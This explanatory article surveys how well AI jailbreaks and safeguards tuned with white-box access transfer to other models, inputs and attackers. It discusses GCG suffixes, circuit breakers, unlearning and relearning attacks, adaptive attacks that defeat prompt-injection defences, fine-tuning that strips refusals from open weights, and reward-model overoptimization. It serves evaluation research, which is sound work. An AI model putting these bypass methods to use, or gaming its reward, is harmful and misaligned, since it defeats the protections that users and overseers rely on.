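# White-box strength and real-world transfer of AI safety interventions

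## White-box access and the interventions tuned with it

White-box strength is how well an attack on an AI model, or a safeguard built into one, performs on the model researchers used to develop it, with full access to read and change the model's internals. Real-world transfer is how well the same attack or safeguard performs on another model, on inputs not tried during development, against a new attacker, or after the model has been trained further. A developer deciding whether to rely on a safeguard needs to know how well it transfers, but often knows only its white-box strength.

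Most of the models are large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Attacks count as safety interventions because researchers use them to test safeguards and because some safeguards consist of training on attacks.

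### Weights, activations and gradients

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every input. At each layer, a language model has one vector, or list of activations, for every token. A probe is a classifier trained on such vectors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small probes on vectors from a middle layer of Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

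The gradient of a score that depends on many numbers is a list of slopes, one for each number, showing how fast the score rises as that number increases. If the score is 3a − 2b, the gradient is (3, −2), so adding 0.01 to a raises the score by 0.03, and adding 0.01 to b lowers it by 0.02. An optimizer, the program that searches for a higher score, increases a and decreases b, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. In a neural network the score may depend on billions of numbers, but one backward pass through the network computes all the slopes.

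Training and attacking use the same calculation on different numbers. In training, the examples stay fixed and the optimizer changes the weights, usually to lower an error. In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the optimizer changes the input. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the standard multi-step attack on an image classifier as

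$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}^{\epsilon}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\right)$$

where x is the image, δ the change added to it, ℓ the classifier's error on the correct label and α the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the error. The clipping keeps every value within ε of the original, so that a person looking at the picture notices nothing.

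Only someone with the right access can compute that gradient. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what a tester can do. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester also has the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples). Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

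Researchers can also use white-box access to one model to tune an attack or a safeguard that they then try on a different model. The first is the source model, which Gu and colleagues call the "surrogate", and the second is the target model.

### Four interventions

The best-known optimized jailbreak is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a short run of tokens to a harmful request to raise the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. Tokens can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. It then runs the model on a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Attacker Moves Second* that optimizing one 20-token suffix takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish to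 a person.

Adversarial training uses attacks as training data. In the stronger version, the trainer repeatedly generates new attacks against the current weights and updates the weights to resist them; a weaker version uses a fixed collection of old attacks. R2D2, a variant of the small open model Mistral 7B, was adversarially trained against GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) reports that GCG succeeded on 88.7% of harmful requests against an ordinary refusal-trained Mistral, but on only 7.8% against R2D2. This comparison favors R2D2 because it was trained on the same attack. R2D2 scored lower than the ordinary model on the ten-point conversation benchmark MT-Bench, at 6.00 compared with 7.60.

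A representation edit changes a model's activations. The simplest kind is a steering vector. To make a model flatter its users less, a developer can record its activations on flattering replies and on matched plain ones, average each group, and subtract the flattering average from the plain one. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model runs pushes its replies towards plainness. Refusal seems to work in a similar way. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) credits Arditi and colleagues with finding one dominant direction that controls it.

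Circuit breakers, the method that Zou and colleagues introduced, build the edit into the weights by further training on two sets of text. One set contains harmful replies, x_s, and the other ordinary material that the model should keep handling as before, x_r. The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

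where h stands for the activations of the old or the new model. The first term falls to zero once the new activations on harmful text stand at right angles to the old ones, and the ReLU function stops the optimizer from pushing past that point. The second term penalizes any drift on ordinary text. Its coefficient starts at nothing and grows during training, while the coefficient on the first term shrinks by half. If training goes as intended, a model that starts on a harmful answer loses the thread and produces nonsense or stops.

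*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes unlearning as a way to erase chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while preserving useful capabilities. A model that merely refuses still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak may bring it out. One unlearning method, RMU, is closely related to circuit breakers. It pushes the model's activations on text about a hazardous subject, such as virology useful for making weapons, towards a single large random vector, which leaves later layers with little usable information. Researchers usually test unlearning with a multiple-choice exam on the subject and count it as successful if the model scores no better than chance. A low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach, so researchers also try a relearning attack, a brief round of fine-tuning meant to bring it back.

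### Closed models, open weights and copied safeguards

Most people use the strongest models through a website or an API, while the weights stay on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also checks for abuse with classifiers, some of which read activations, and with offline detection. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk get a model that refuses more. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

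An attacker facing such a system can send a prompt, read the reply, revise and try again. How much each try reveals depends on the interface. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes interfaces that return only the final label from those that return confidence scores. It notes that rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion can cap the number of tries. The attacker can also develop an attack on an open model and hope it transfers to the closed one. But the attacker cannot compute gradients on the closed model, switch off its classifiers or stop the company from changing it, and cannot easily tell which component blocked a request.

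Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards, so a jailbreak score measured on one does not apply to the other. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the interface, which gives customers partial white-box access.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with the weights, and that fine-tuning can remove refusals or add harmful skills. A developer who finds a problem after release can make the model harder to get by no longer offering it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. In 2025, OpenAI was able to withdraw a version of its closed model GPT-4o after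 outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot recall copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

The attacker's limits here are practical. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they conclude that the danger from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These requirements offer little protection with smaller models. Even where a safeguard withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, Casper and colleagues estimate that the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard it would be to get suitable training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious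 actors may also use open weights to find vulnerabilities in similar closed systems.

Developers also reuse safeguards from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model has the same cyber safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities. Its protections against chemical and biological misuse are the same as those for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two models before it.

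"The same safeguard" can mean a policy, a training recipe or an object such as a steering vector, and objects are the hardest to transfer between models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) explains that a safety vector from one model can be used in another only if both models' activations have the same number of dimensions. No two models in the paper's first experiments met this condition, so its transfer test used two others, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. A probe is also hard to transfer because its weights are fitted to one model's activations, so it will normally have to be refitted for a new model.

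An attacker with months of access to the old model can replay every jailbreak that worked on it, but cannot tell from outside whether the developer retuned the safeguard for the new model. OpenAI runs such replays itself to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing stay blocked on Astra. The old model is the source and the new one is the target, and the developer is relying on transfer between them.

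### Attack success rate and adaptive attacks

Attacks are usually compared by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily two such rates can fail to be comparable. In one of their cases, a study reported 89% for its own method, which varies the settings for sampling replies, and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. The study drew 392 replies to each request with its own method and submitted only the most promising to the judge, but drew just one reply with GCG. Even an attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

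Somebody or something also has to judge which replies count as harmful: a person, a keyword rule or, often, another model. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates come out at 60% and 46%. A drop between source model and target model can therefore arise from the judge, or from a different number of tries, with no change in how well the attack works.

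An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. MELON defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model in a file or web page. It runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 76% of the time with an automated search that did not account for this second run, and 95% of the time when the search had a full description of it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, although most of those defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

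Adaptive and white-box are separate properties of an attack, though people conflate them. A tester can run GCG with full gradients without adapting the attack to the defence. Another can adapt to the defence without white-box access, by reading a description of it and writing prompts by hand through the public interface.

### Why researchers test with white-box access

Researchers use white-box access partly because it makes attacks faster and less expensive to run. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, and a black-box attacker who estimates the gradient one number at a time needs at least that many queries for a single step. Later black-box methods need fewer queries, but a white-box attacker gets the exact gradient from one backward pass. GCG's 256,000 queries per suffix are slow even on a researcher's own machines, and through a commercial interface they would also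 run into fees and rate limits. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another laboratory can rerun the test on an identical model a year later, whereas a company may update a closed model at any time.

White-box attacks are also usually stronger, so we can be more confident in a safeguard that survives them. In their paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, and that white-box access allows attacks with no black-box counterpart. For instance, a tester can perturb the activations directly to look for failures that would be hard to trigger through text.

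That argument is strongest for images, where gradient attacks dominate, and weaker for text. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work on the text itself. On a subset of their scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a red-teaming contest collectively succeeded on every scenario. Black-box tests also produce results that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. A jailbreak that works through the public interface has bypassed any filters around the model, whereas an attack on the bare weights has not been tested against them.

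## What the claim says and how it can be measured

The white-box peak of an attack or safeguard is the best score it reaches after researchers have tuned it with white-box access. The claim is that a very high peak predicts worse results elsewhere. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) stated an early version for attacks on image classifiers in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Of the three attack methods they compared, the one that most often fooled its source model transferred least. They wrote that there "might be an inverse relationship" between a method's power to fool a network and its transfer. They suggested overfitting as one possible explanation, since methods that take many steps may adapt to details of one network's weights that other networks do not share.

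They added that they had not studied the matter further. Most of their paper is about adversarial training, which protected their networks against one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) still cites the remark when describing a "popular belief" that strength is at odds with transfer, a belief it then disputes.

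### The 2016 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained four classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models A and B had the same design, Inception v3, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Model C replaced one component of that design, and model D was the newer Inception v4. The researchers took 1,000 test images, altered each one to make a chosen source model misclassify it, and tested all four models on the altered images. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

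The basic iterative method is the multi-step gradient attack described earlier, with 20 steps of size 1. The one-step method makes the whole change of 16 in a single step. The least-likely-class method also takes 20 small steps, but it pushes the image towards the label to which the source model gives the lowest probability, which for a picture of a dog might be "aeroplane".

The results below are for attacks built on A and tried on B. An error means that the model's top guess was wrong.

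| Attack built on A | Error on A | Error on B | Error on B divided by error on A | Share of successes on A that B also got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 65% | 52% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 0.65 | 46% |
| Least likely class | 100% | 32% | 0.32 | 13% |

The fourth column is a transfer ratio, the effect in the new setting divided by the effect in the tuned setting. It falls at each row, which fits the claim. But an attacker who wants to fool B cares about the third column, where the first two methods are nearly tied. The ratio fell between those two methods because going from one step to twenty raised the error on A, the denominator, by 13 points and barely changed the error on B.

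The basic iterative method does worse in other parts of the data. In all twelve pairings of a source with a different target, its images caused fewer errors on the target than the one-step images did, by 1 to 10 points. The gap is wider when an error means that the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the basic iterative method causes an error rate of 76% on A, against 46% for the one-step method, but only 17% on B, against 28%, so here the stronger attack also did worse in absolute terms.

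These errors include images that B gets wrong without any attack. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean test images. Subtracting 22 points from every figure leaves added errors of roughly 43, 56 and 78 points on A and 30, 29 and 10 on B, and the ratios become 0.70, 0.52 and 0.13. The order of the methods stays the same, but the least-likely-class method now looks much worse, because most of its 32% error on B was not caused by the attack. The last column of the table instead counts only images that A classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share of those that B got wrong. That share still includes a few images that B would have misclassified anyway.

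A bigger difficulty is that the least-likely-class method pushes the image towards a particular wrong label, the one to which the source model gives the lowest probability, while the other two methods only try to make the correct label less likely. Its poor transfer might come from this different goal rather than from its strength, and excluding it leaves only two rows in the table.

The one-step method always moves pixels by the full allowance of 16, whereas the iterative method's twenty steps of 1 can partly cancel out, so some pixels move less. Zhang and colleagues argue that these smaller changes explain at least part of the 2016 result, and report that the iterative attack overtakes the one-step attack once it runs for long enough.

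When Kurakin and colleagues raised the limit on the size of the change from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1% for each method, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. So the paper that proposed the inverse relationship also reports that attacks transfer better when strengthened in this way.

### The argument in four premises

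Overfitting was proposed as a one-sentence guess, but it can be expanded into an argument with four premises. First, tuning exploits quirks of the source model, meaning accidental features that come from things such as its starting weights or the order of its training data. Second, the share of the score that comes from these quirks grows with tuning. Third, the quirks do not carry over to other settings. Fourth, the intervention is used in a different setting from the one where it was tuned.

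A small calculation shows how far these premises lead. Let g be the part of the white-box score that depends on things the source model has in common with the new setting, and q the part that depends on quirks. In the new setting only g is left, so

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{g}{g+q}$$

Suppose light tuning gives g = 30 and q = 10, and heavy tuning gives g = 40 and q = 50. The ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.44, but the effect in the new setting rises from 30 to 40. All four premises hold in this example, and the extra tuning was still worth doing. Absolute success falls only if tuning reduces g, which could happen if an attack has a fixed allowance of pixel changes and uses more of it on quirks. This reduction in g is a further assumption, which the phrase "inverse relationship" makes easy to overlook.

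Evidence that optimized attacks work through patterns any well-trained model would use would refute the idea that tuning exploits quirks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found such evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training images so that a standard classifier assigned each to a wrong class, relabelled every image with that wrong class, and trained a new classifier only on these images. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the new classifier did well on ordinary images with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart. Different models are likely to learn the same patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer at all.

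But some attacks exploit quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed an attack to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still answered correctly. It succeeded on its source model 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a standard gradient attack. On a freshly trained network, it succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. An attack can therefore rely almost entirely on quirks, and this can't be seen from its white-box score.

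The premise that the share of quirks grows with tuning fails if the transfer ratio holds steady or rises as an attack runs longer. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, checked this for DiffPrivate, an attack that subtly edits a photograph of a face so that face-recognition software no longer matches it to the right person. They let the attack continue after it had fooled the source model, when it would normally stop, and averaged the transfer ratio over seven models, each used in turn as the source. The ratio rose from 0.533 after 20 steps to 0.610 after 70, with small ups and downs in between. White-box success was also highest at 70 steps. With only 216 pairs of photographs, the rise could be partly noise, but the results show no sign of the fall that overfitting should produce.

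The premise that quirks do not carry over risks being true by definition, because anything that does carry over can be said not to be a quirk. Testing it requires a definition of "quirk" that does not depend on transfer. For example, a quirk could be any feature of a model that disappears when its developer retrains the same design from a new random start. The premise would then be false if an attack that relies on such a feature still works on the target. This is quite likely when the target is a fine-tuned copy of the source, because the copy inherits most of the source's weights, including their accidental features.

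An attacker can also make a source model more like the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained open language models to imitate other models' replies to harmless requests. Jailbreaks tuned on the imitators transferred better to the imitated models than jailbreaks tuned on the same source models before this training. How well a jailbreak transfers evidently depends on the pair of models.

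Finally, real use sometimes matches the tuned setting. Someone who tunes a jailbreak on downloaded weights and then uses it on those same weights needs no transfer to another model, and if the request is also the same, the white-box score is the real-world result. The assumption that real use differs from the tuned setting is much safer for closed models. It is also safe for safeguards in general, because attackers choose their own methods.

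### Comparing methods, adding effort and picking winners

"Stronger attacks transfer less" can be a claim about different methods, about one method given more effort, or about the best of many candidates. One of these claims can be true when another is false, but people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The 2016 experiment compared methods, which can differ in many ways besides strength. The least-likely-class attack, for example, also had a different goal. Nakkiran's two attacks are the extreme case, with white-box scores one point apart and transfer that differs by a factor of 65. Even if ranking five methods by transfer exactly reversed their ranking by white-box strength, that would not show that a researcher should stop tuning any one of them early.

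If the claim is about overfitting, then running the same method for longer should at some point make transfer stop improving and get worse. The results at different step counts in *StyleAT* go against this prediction.

Such tests need a definition of strength other than success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Once an attack fools the source model on every image, further steps cannot raise its success rate, but they can make the model more confident in its wrong answer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attacks that look for the smallest change that flips the label from attacks that use all the change they are allowed to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. Both kinds can reach 100% success on the source model, but the second kind is more likely to transfer, which the paper describes as already widely acknowledged. If strength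 is measured by the source model's confidence in its wrong answer, then stronger attacks often transfer better.

Picking the winner means trying many candidates and keeping those that score best on the source model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) incidentally tested the effect of this selection in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed altered images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to the same classifier. They did this with randomly chosen images, and again with images selected because the classifier had misclassified the altered version with at least 80% confidence. They then measured the "destruction rate", the share of successful attacks that stop working once photographed.

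At the largest size of change, picking images lowered the destruction rate for the one-step method from 12.5% to 5.1%. It raised the rate from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. Each figure comes from at most 102 images, but the direction was the same at all four sizes of change tested. The paper's explanation is that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" of pixel values that a camera destroys.

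Picking the attacks that score highest on a source model has looked more useful with language models. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models. Prompts that scored higher on one model were more likely to succeed on another. The source score predicted success consistently well between models with similar activations, but erratically between dissimilar ones. The prompts were fixed rather than optimized against each source model, which may be why the result resembles that for one-step images. A high score is mostly a sign of a good attack when the candidates have not been adapted to the source, but after many steps of optimization it may instead reflect how closely they fit that model.

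### Other models, inputs, attacks and weights

An intervention can be tested on a new model, on new inputs, against a new attack or after a change in the weights, and it may work in one of these cases but not the others. The 2016 comparison of A with B tested only transfer to a new model, and B is about as similar to A as an independently trained model can be. The photographs were a test of new inputs, since the camera changed the image while the classifier stayed the same.

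For language models, a new input might be a harmful request that wasn't used to tune a GCG suffix, or a conversation in a language missing from the examples used to build a steering vector. A new attack might be a person writing persuasive prompts by hand against a model trained to resist GCG. Changes to the weights matter most for open models, but developers also keep training their own closed models after adding a safeguard.

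A model's resistance to attacks that change only the prompt can differ greatly from its resistance to attacks that alter its activations or weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used the method behind circuit breakers to make an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn hazardous biology. The model's score on a multiple-choice exam on the subject fell from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt attacks raised the score to 28%, while the best of six attacks on the model's activations or weights raised it to 66%.

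The safeguard took 44 points off the original 70% before any attack, 42 under the prompt attacks and 4 after tampering. Its transfer ratio is therefore 0.95 for new prompts and 0.09 for changes inside the model. Both ratios describe the same safeguard on the same exam, so a transfer ratio means little unless the kind of change is stated. Weight changes are also a hard test for refusal training. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that all 21 open-weight models it tested could be made highly harmful while staying useful.

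### Why a defence score is only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the attacked model has a weakness, however much tuning it took to find the input. Anyone with the same model can run the researcher's input and check that the model fails. If the attack does not work on a second model, the first still has its weakness, and the second may have other weaknesses that this attack does not reach.

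A high defence score is limited evidence of robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is fully effective only if no attack can get past it, and nobody can try every attack. Random testing hardly helps, because if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker will deliberately search for one.

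In symbols, let R(a) be the share of inputs on which a model holds up against attack a. Let T be the set of attacks that the researchers tried, and P the set of all attacks that a real attacker could use. T is part of P, so

$$\min_{a \in T} R(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in P} R(a)$$

The left side is the robustness the researchers can report, and adding an attack to T can lower it but never raise it. A real attacker can also choose a different attack for each input, which can lower robustness further. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore suggests scoring each image by whichever attack does best on it. If one attack breaks 40 images out of 100 and another breaks 30 different ones, the model is 60% robust to the first and 70% robust to the second, but it resists both on only 30 images.

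How much the reported figure overstates the true one depends on how good the attacks are. Some defences distort the model's gradients, an effect called gradient masking. Gradient attacks then fail even though inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker may find them with ordinary black-box queries. Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. This implication holds for the best possible white-box attacker, but not necessarily for the particular white-box attack a researcher ran.

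*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to tell when an attack is too weak to test a defence. The researcher modifies the defended model so that some inputs are certain to fool it, then runs the same attack on the modified model. If the attack cannot find such an input, its failure against the original defence is poor evidence of robustness.

So a defence's score can be expected to fall under new attacks, even if its developer didn't tune it excessively. A drop from 95% to 60% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an inverse relationship. Better evidence would be if several defences faced the same new attack and those with the highest original scores ended up below those with modest ones.

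Attack scores don't have to fall when an attack is transferred to another model. Demontis and colleagues found that transfer depends strongly on how vulnerable the target is to begin with, so an attack tuned on a source model that is hard to attack could do better on a more vulnerable target, giving a transfer ratio above 1.

Developers can bring the reported defence score closer to the true one by finishing with an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this to evaluating a model on test data. As with test data, if developers change the defence after seeing the result, the attack has become part of the tuning, and the changed defence needs a new adaptive attack.

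## Selection and overfitting: when high scores shrink and when rankings reverse

A high score can fall in a new setting for purely statistical reasons, even if nobody has overtuned anything. Suppose a researcher has many versions of an attack or a safeguard and scores each one on the source model. Write each score as

$$S = G + E$$

where G is the part that carries over to the new setting and E the part specific to the source model. E might be large because other models represent the same feature differently, so that a change that exploits it on the source does nothing on them. Across all the versions E averages zero, so it raises some scores and lowers others. The researcher sees only S and wants to know G.

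### How far to shrink a high score

Assume that G and E are independent and normally distributed (both follow the bell curve), and let m be the average of G. We look for a number k that makes the remainder G − kS unrelated to S. Since G and E are independent, the covariance of G − kS with S is

$$\mathrm{var}(G) - k\,\big(\mathrm{var}(G)+\mathrm{var}(E)\big)$$

which is zero when k = var(G)/(var(G) + var(E)). With normal variables, zero covariance means that S carries no information at all about the remainder, which therefore averages m − km whatever the score. Adding kS back gives

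$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid S] = m + k\,(S - m), \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{var}(G)}{\mathrm{var}(G)+\mathrm{var}(E)}$$

The left side is the average of G among versions that score S. The formula moves every score towards the overall average, keeping a fraction k of its distance from that average.

If m = 50 and the standard deviations are 5 for G and 10 for E, the variances are 25 and 100, so k = 0.2. A version that scores 80 is 30 points above average, but only 6 of those points should carry over, so the prediction is 56. Results for individual versions vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a result near 80 would be very unlikely. If we swap the standard deviations of G and E, k rises to 0.8 and the prediction for a score of 80 rises to 74.

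With k = 0.2, the predicted results for scores of 60, 80 and 100 are 52, 56 and 60. The transfer ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.60, even though the predicted result rises. Selection alone should make the transfer ratio fall as scores rise, so a falling ratio can't show that the top-scoring versions are worse.

The formula assumes normal distributions, which have no upper limit. It therefore suits scores such as a model's confidence in its wrong answer better than success rates of 95% or more, which are close to their maximum of 100%.

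### Picking the winner

Now suppose that 100 versions are all equally good, with G = 50 for each, and that E still has a standard deviation of 10. The researcher keeps the version with the highest score. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the average of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

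$$\big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4$$

For n = 100 this is about 2.5, so the winner scores around 75 and then scores 50 elsewhere. The excess is about 15 points with 10 versions and 32 with 1,000, so it grows slowly once the pool is large.

This is the winner's curse. It also affects firms bidding for a contract, where the lowest bid probably comes from a firm that has underestimated its costs. When people choose among options, it is often called the optimizer's curse. Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the choice itself is not bad. The mistake is to take the winner's score as an estimate of its value.

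We can see both points by letting the 100 versions differ in quality again, with standard deviations of 5 for G and 10 for E. The winner now scores about 78 and delivers about 56, which is 22 points less than its score but 6 points more than a version picked at random would deliver. The best of the 100 versions would deliver about 63, but the researcher can't identify it from the source scores.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several definitions of the winner's curse. One is the gap between the winner's score and its true value, which is 22 points here. Another is the gap between the winner's score and the true value of the best available option, which is about 15 points. A developer about to rely on a safeguard needs the first comparison. According to the paper, uncorrected scores should work well for choosing between options, because only which option wins matters for that choice.

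Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, report that the expected disappointment from the curse shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. The winner is then more likely to have won because it is better.

Unlike ordinary measurement noise, E doesn't average out when a researcher repeats the test on the source model. An attack that scores 80 because of that model's quirks will score 80 again, so only a test in another setting can reveal E.

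### Why selection alone usually keeps the order

As long as k is positive, a higher score predicts a higher result. In the example, 80 predicts 56 and 70 predicts 54. If selection is the only effect, we should therefore expect high scores to fall and the gaps between versions to narrow, but the predicted order stays the same.

Individual pairs will still reverse order by chance. With the same figures, a version that scored 70 turns out better than one that scored 80 about 38% of the time, so a single case in which the lower-scoring version transfers better is very weak evidence that higher scores predict worse transfer.

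The order is also guaranteed to stay the same only if the same k and m apply to every version. Suppose the version that scored 70 came from a method whose source-specific part has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10. Its k is then 0.5 and its predicted result is 60, higher than the 56 predicted for the version that scored 80. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in online experiments at Meta by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor.

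The assumption of normality also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum, a goal plus an independent error, with other distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but do occur, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A fairly high score still suggests a good version, but an extremely high one probably combines a huge E with an ordinary G, so selection alone can reverse the ranking.

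Whether this happens in practice depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. It proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a language model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training. The reward models it tested looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but a reward model's errors may not resemble the source-specific part of a jailbreak's score.

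In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers optimized language models against an imperfect reward model and used a separate "gold" model to measure true quality. If the gold score and the imperfect model's error had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising with the imperfect score. It rose and then fell, so the paper concludes that either the error had some other distribution or something besides error contributed.

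### Two ways to reverse a ranking

The most plausible way to get a reversal is for G to fall as E rises. If the two parts are jointly normal but not independent, the predicted change in G for each extra point of score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(G) + \mathrm{cov}(G,E)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

This is negative when cov(G,E) is below −var(G), which means that a version must have, on average, more than one extra point of E for each point of G it lacks. A milder trade-off increases the shrinkage but does not reverse the order. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence, and finds that the dependence between goal and error can matter in addition to their tails.

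Methods can differ systematically in this way. Suppose one method produces attacks with a general part of 50 and a specific part of 10, and another produces attacks with 35 and 45. The second method scores higher on the source model (80 to 60) because its 35-point gain in the specific part exceeds its 15-point loss in the general part. It scores lower on other models (35 to 50), where only the general part counts. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step and least-likely-class attacks show the same pattern.

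Choosing the highest-scoring attack within each method can still work. If a researcher plots many attacks from both methods on one chart, the overall trend may slope down even though the trend within each method slopes up. That chart would be a good reason to prefer the first method, but not to pick a low-scoring attack from either.

A fixed budget can reverse rankings within a single method. GCG, for example, has a limited number of tokens. In a hypothetical 20-token suffix, each position holds either a general token, which adds 2.5 points on every model, or a specific one, which adds 4 points on the source model and nothing elsewhere. (Real tokens don't add up so neatly.) Twenty general tokens score 50 on all models. Replacing ten of them with specific ones raises the source score to 65 and lowers the score elsewhere to 25. An optimizer that uses only the source score will make every such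 replacement.

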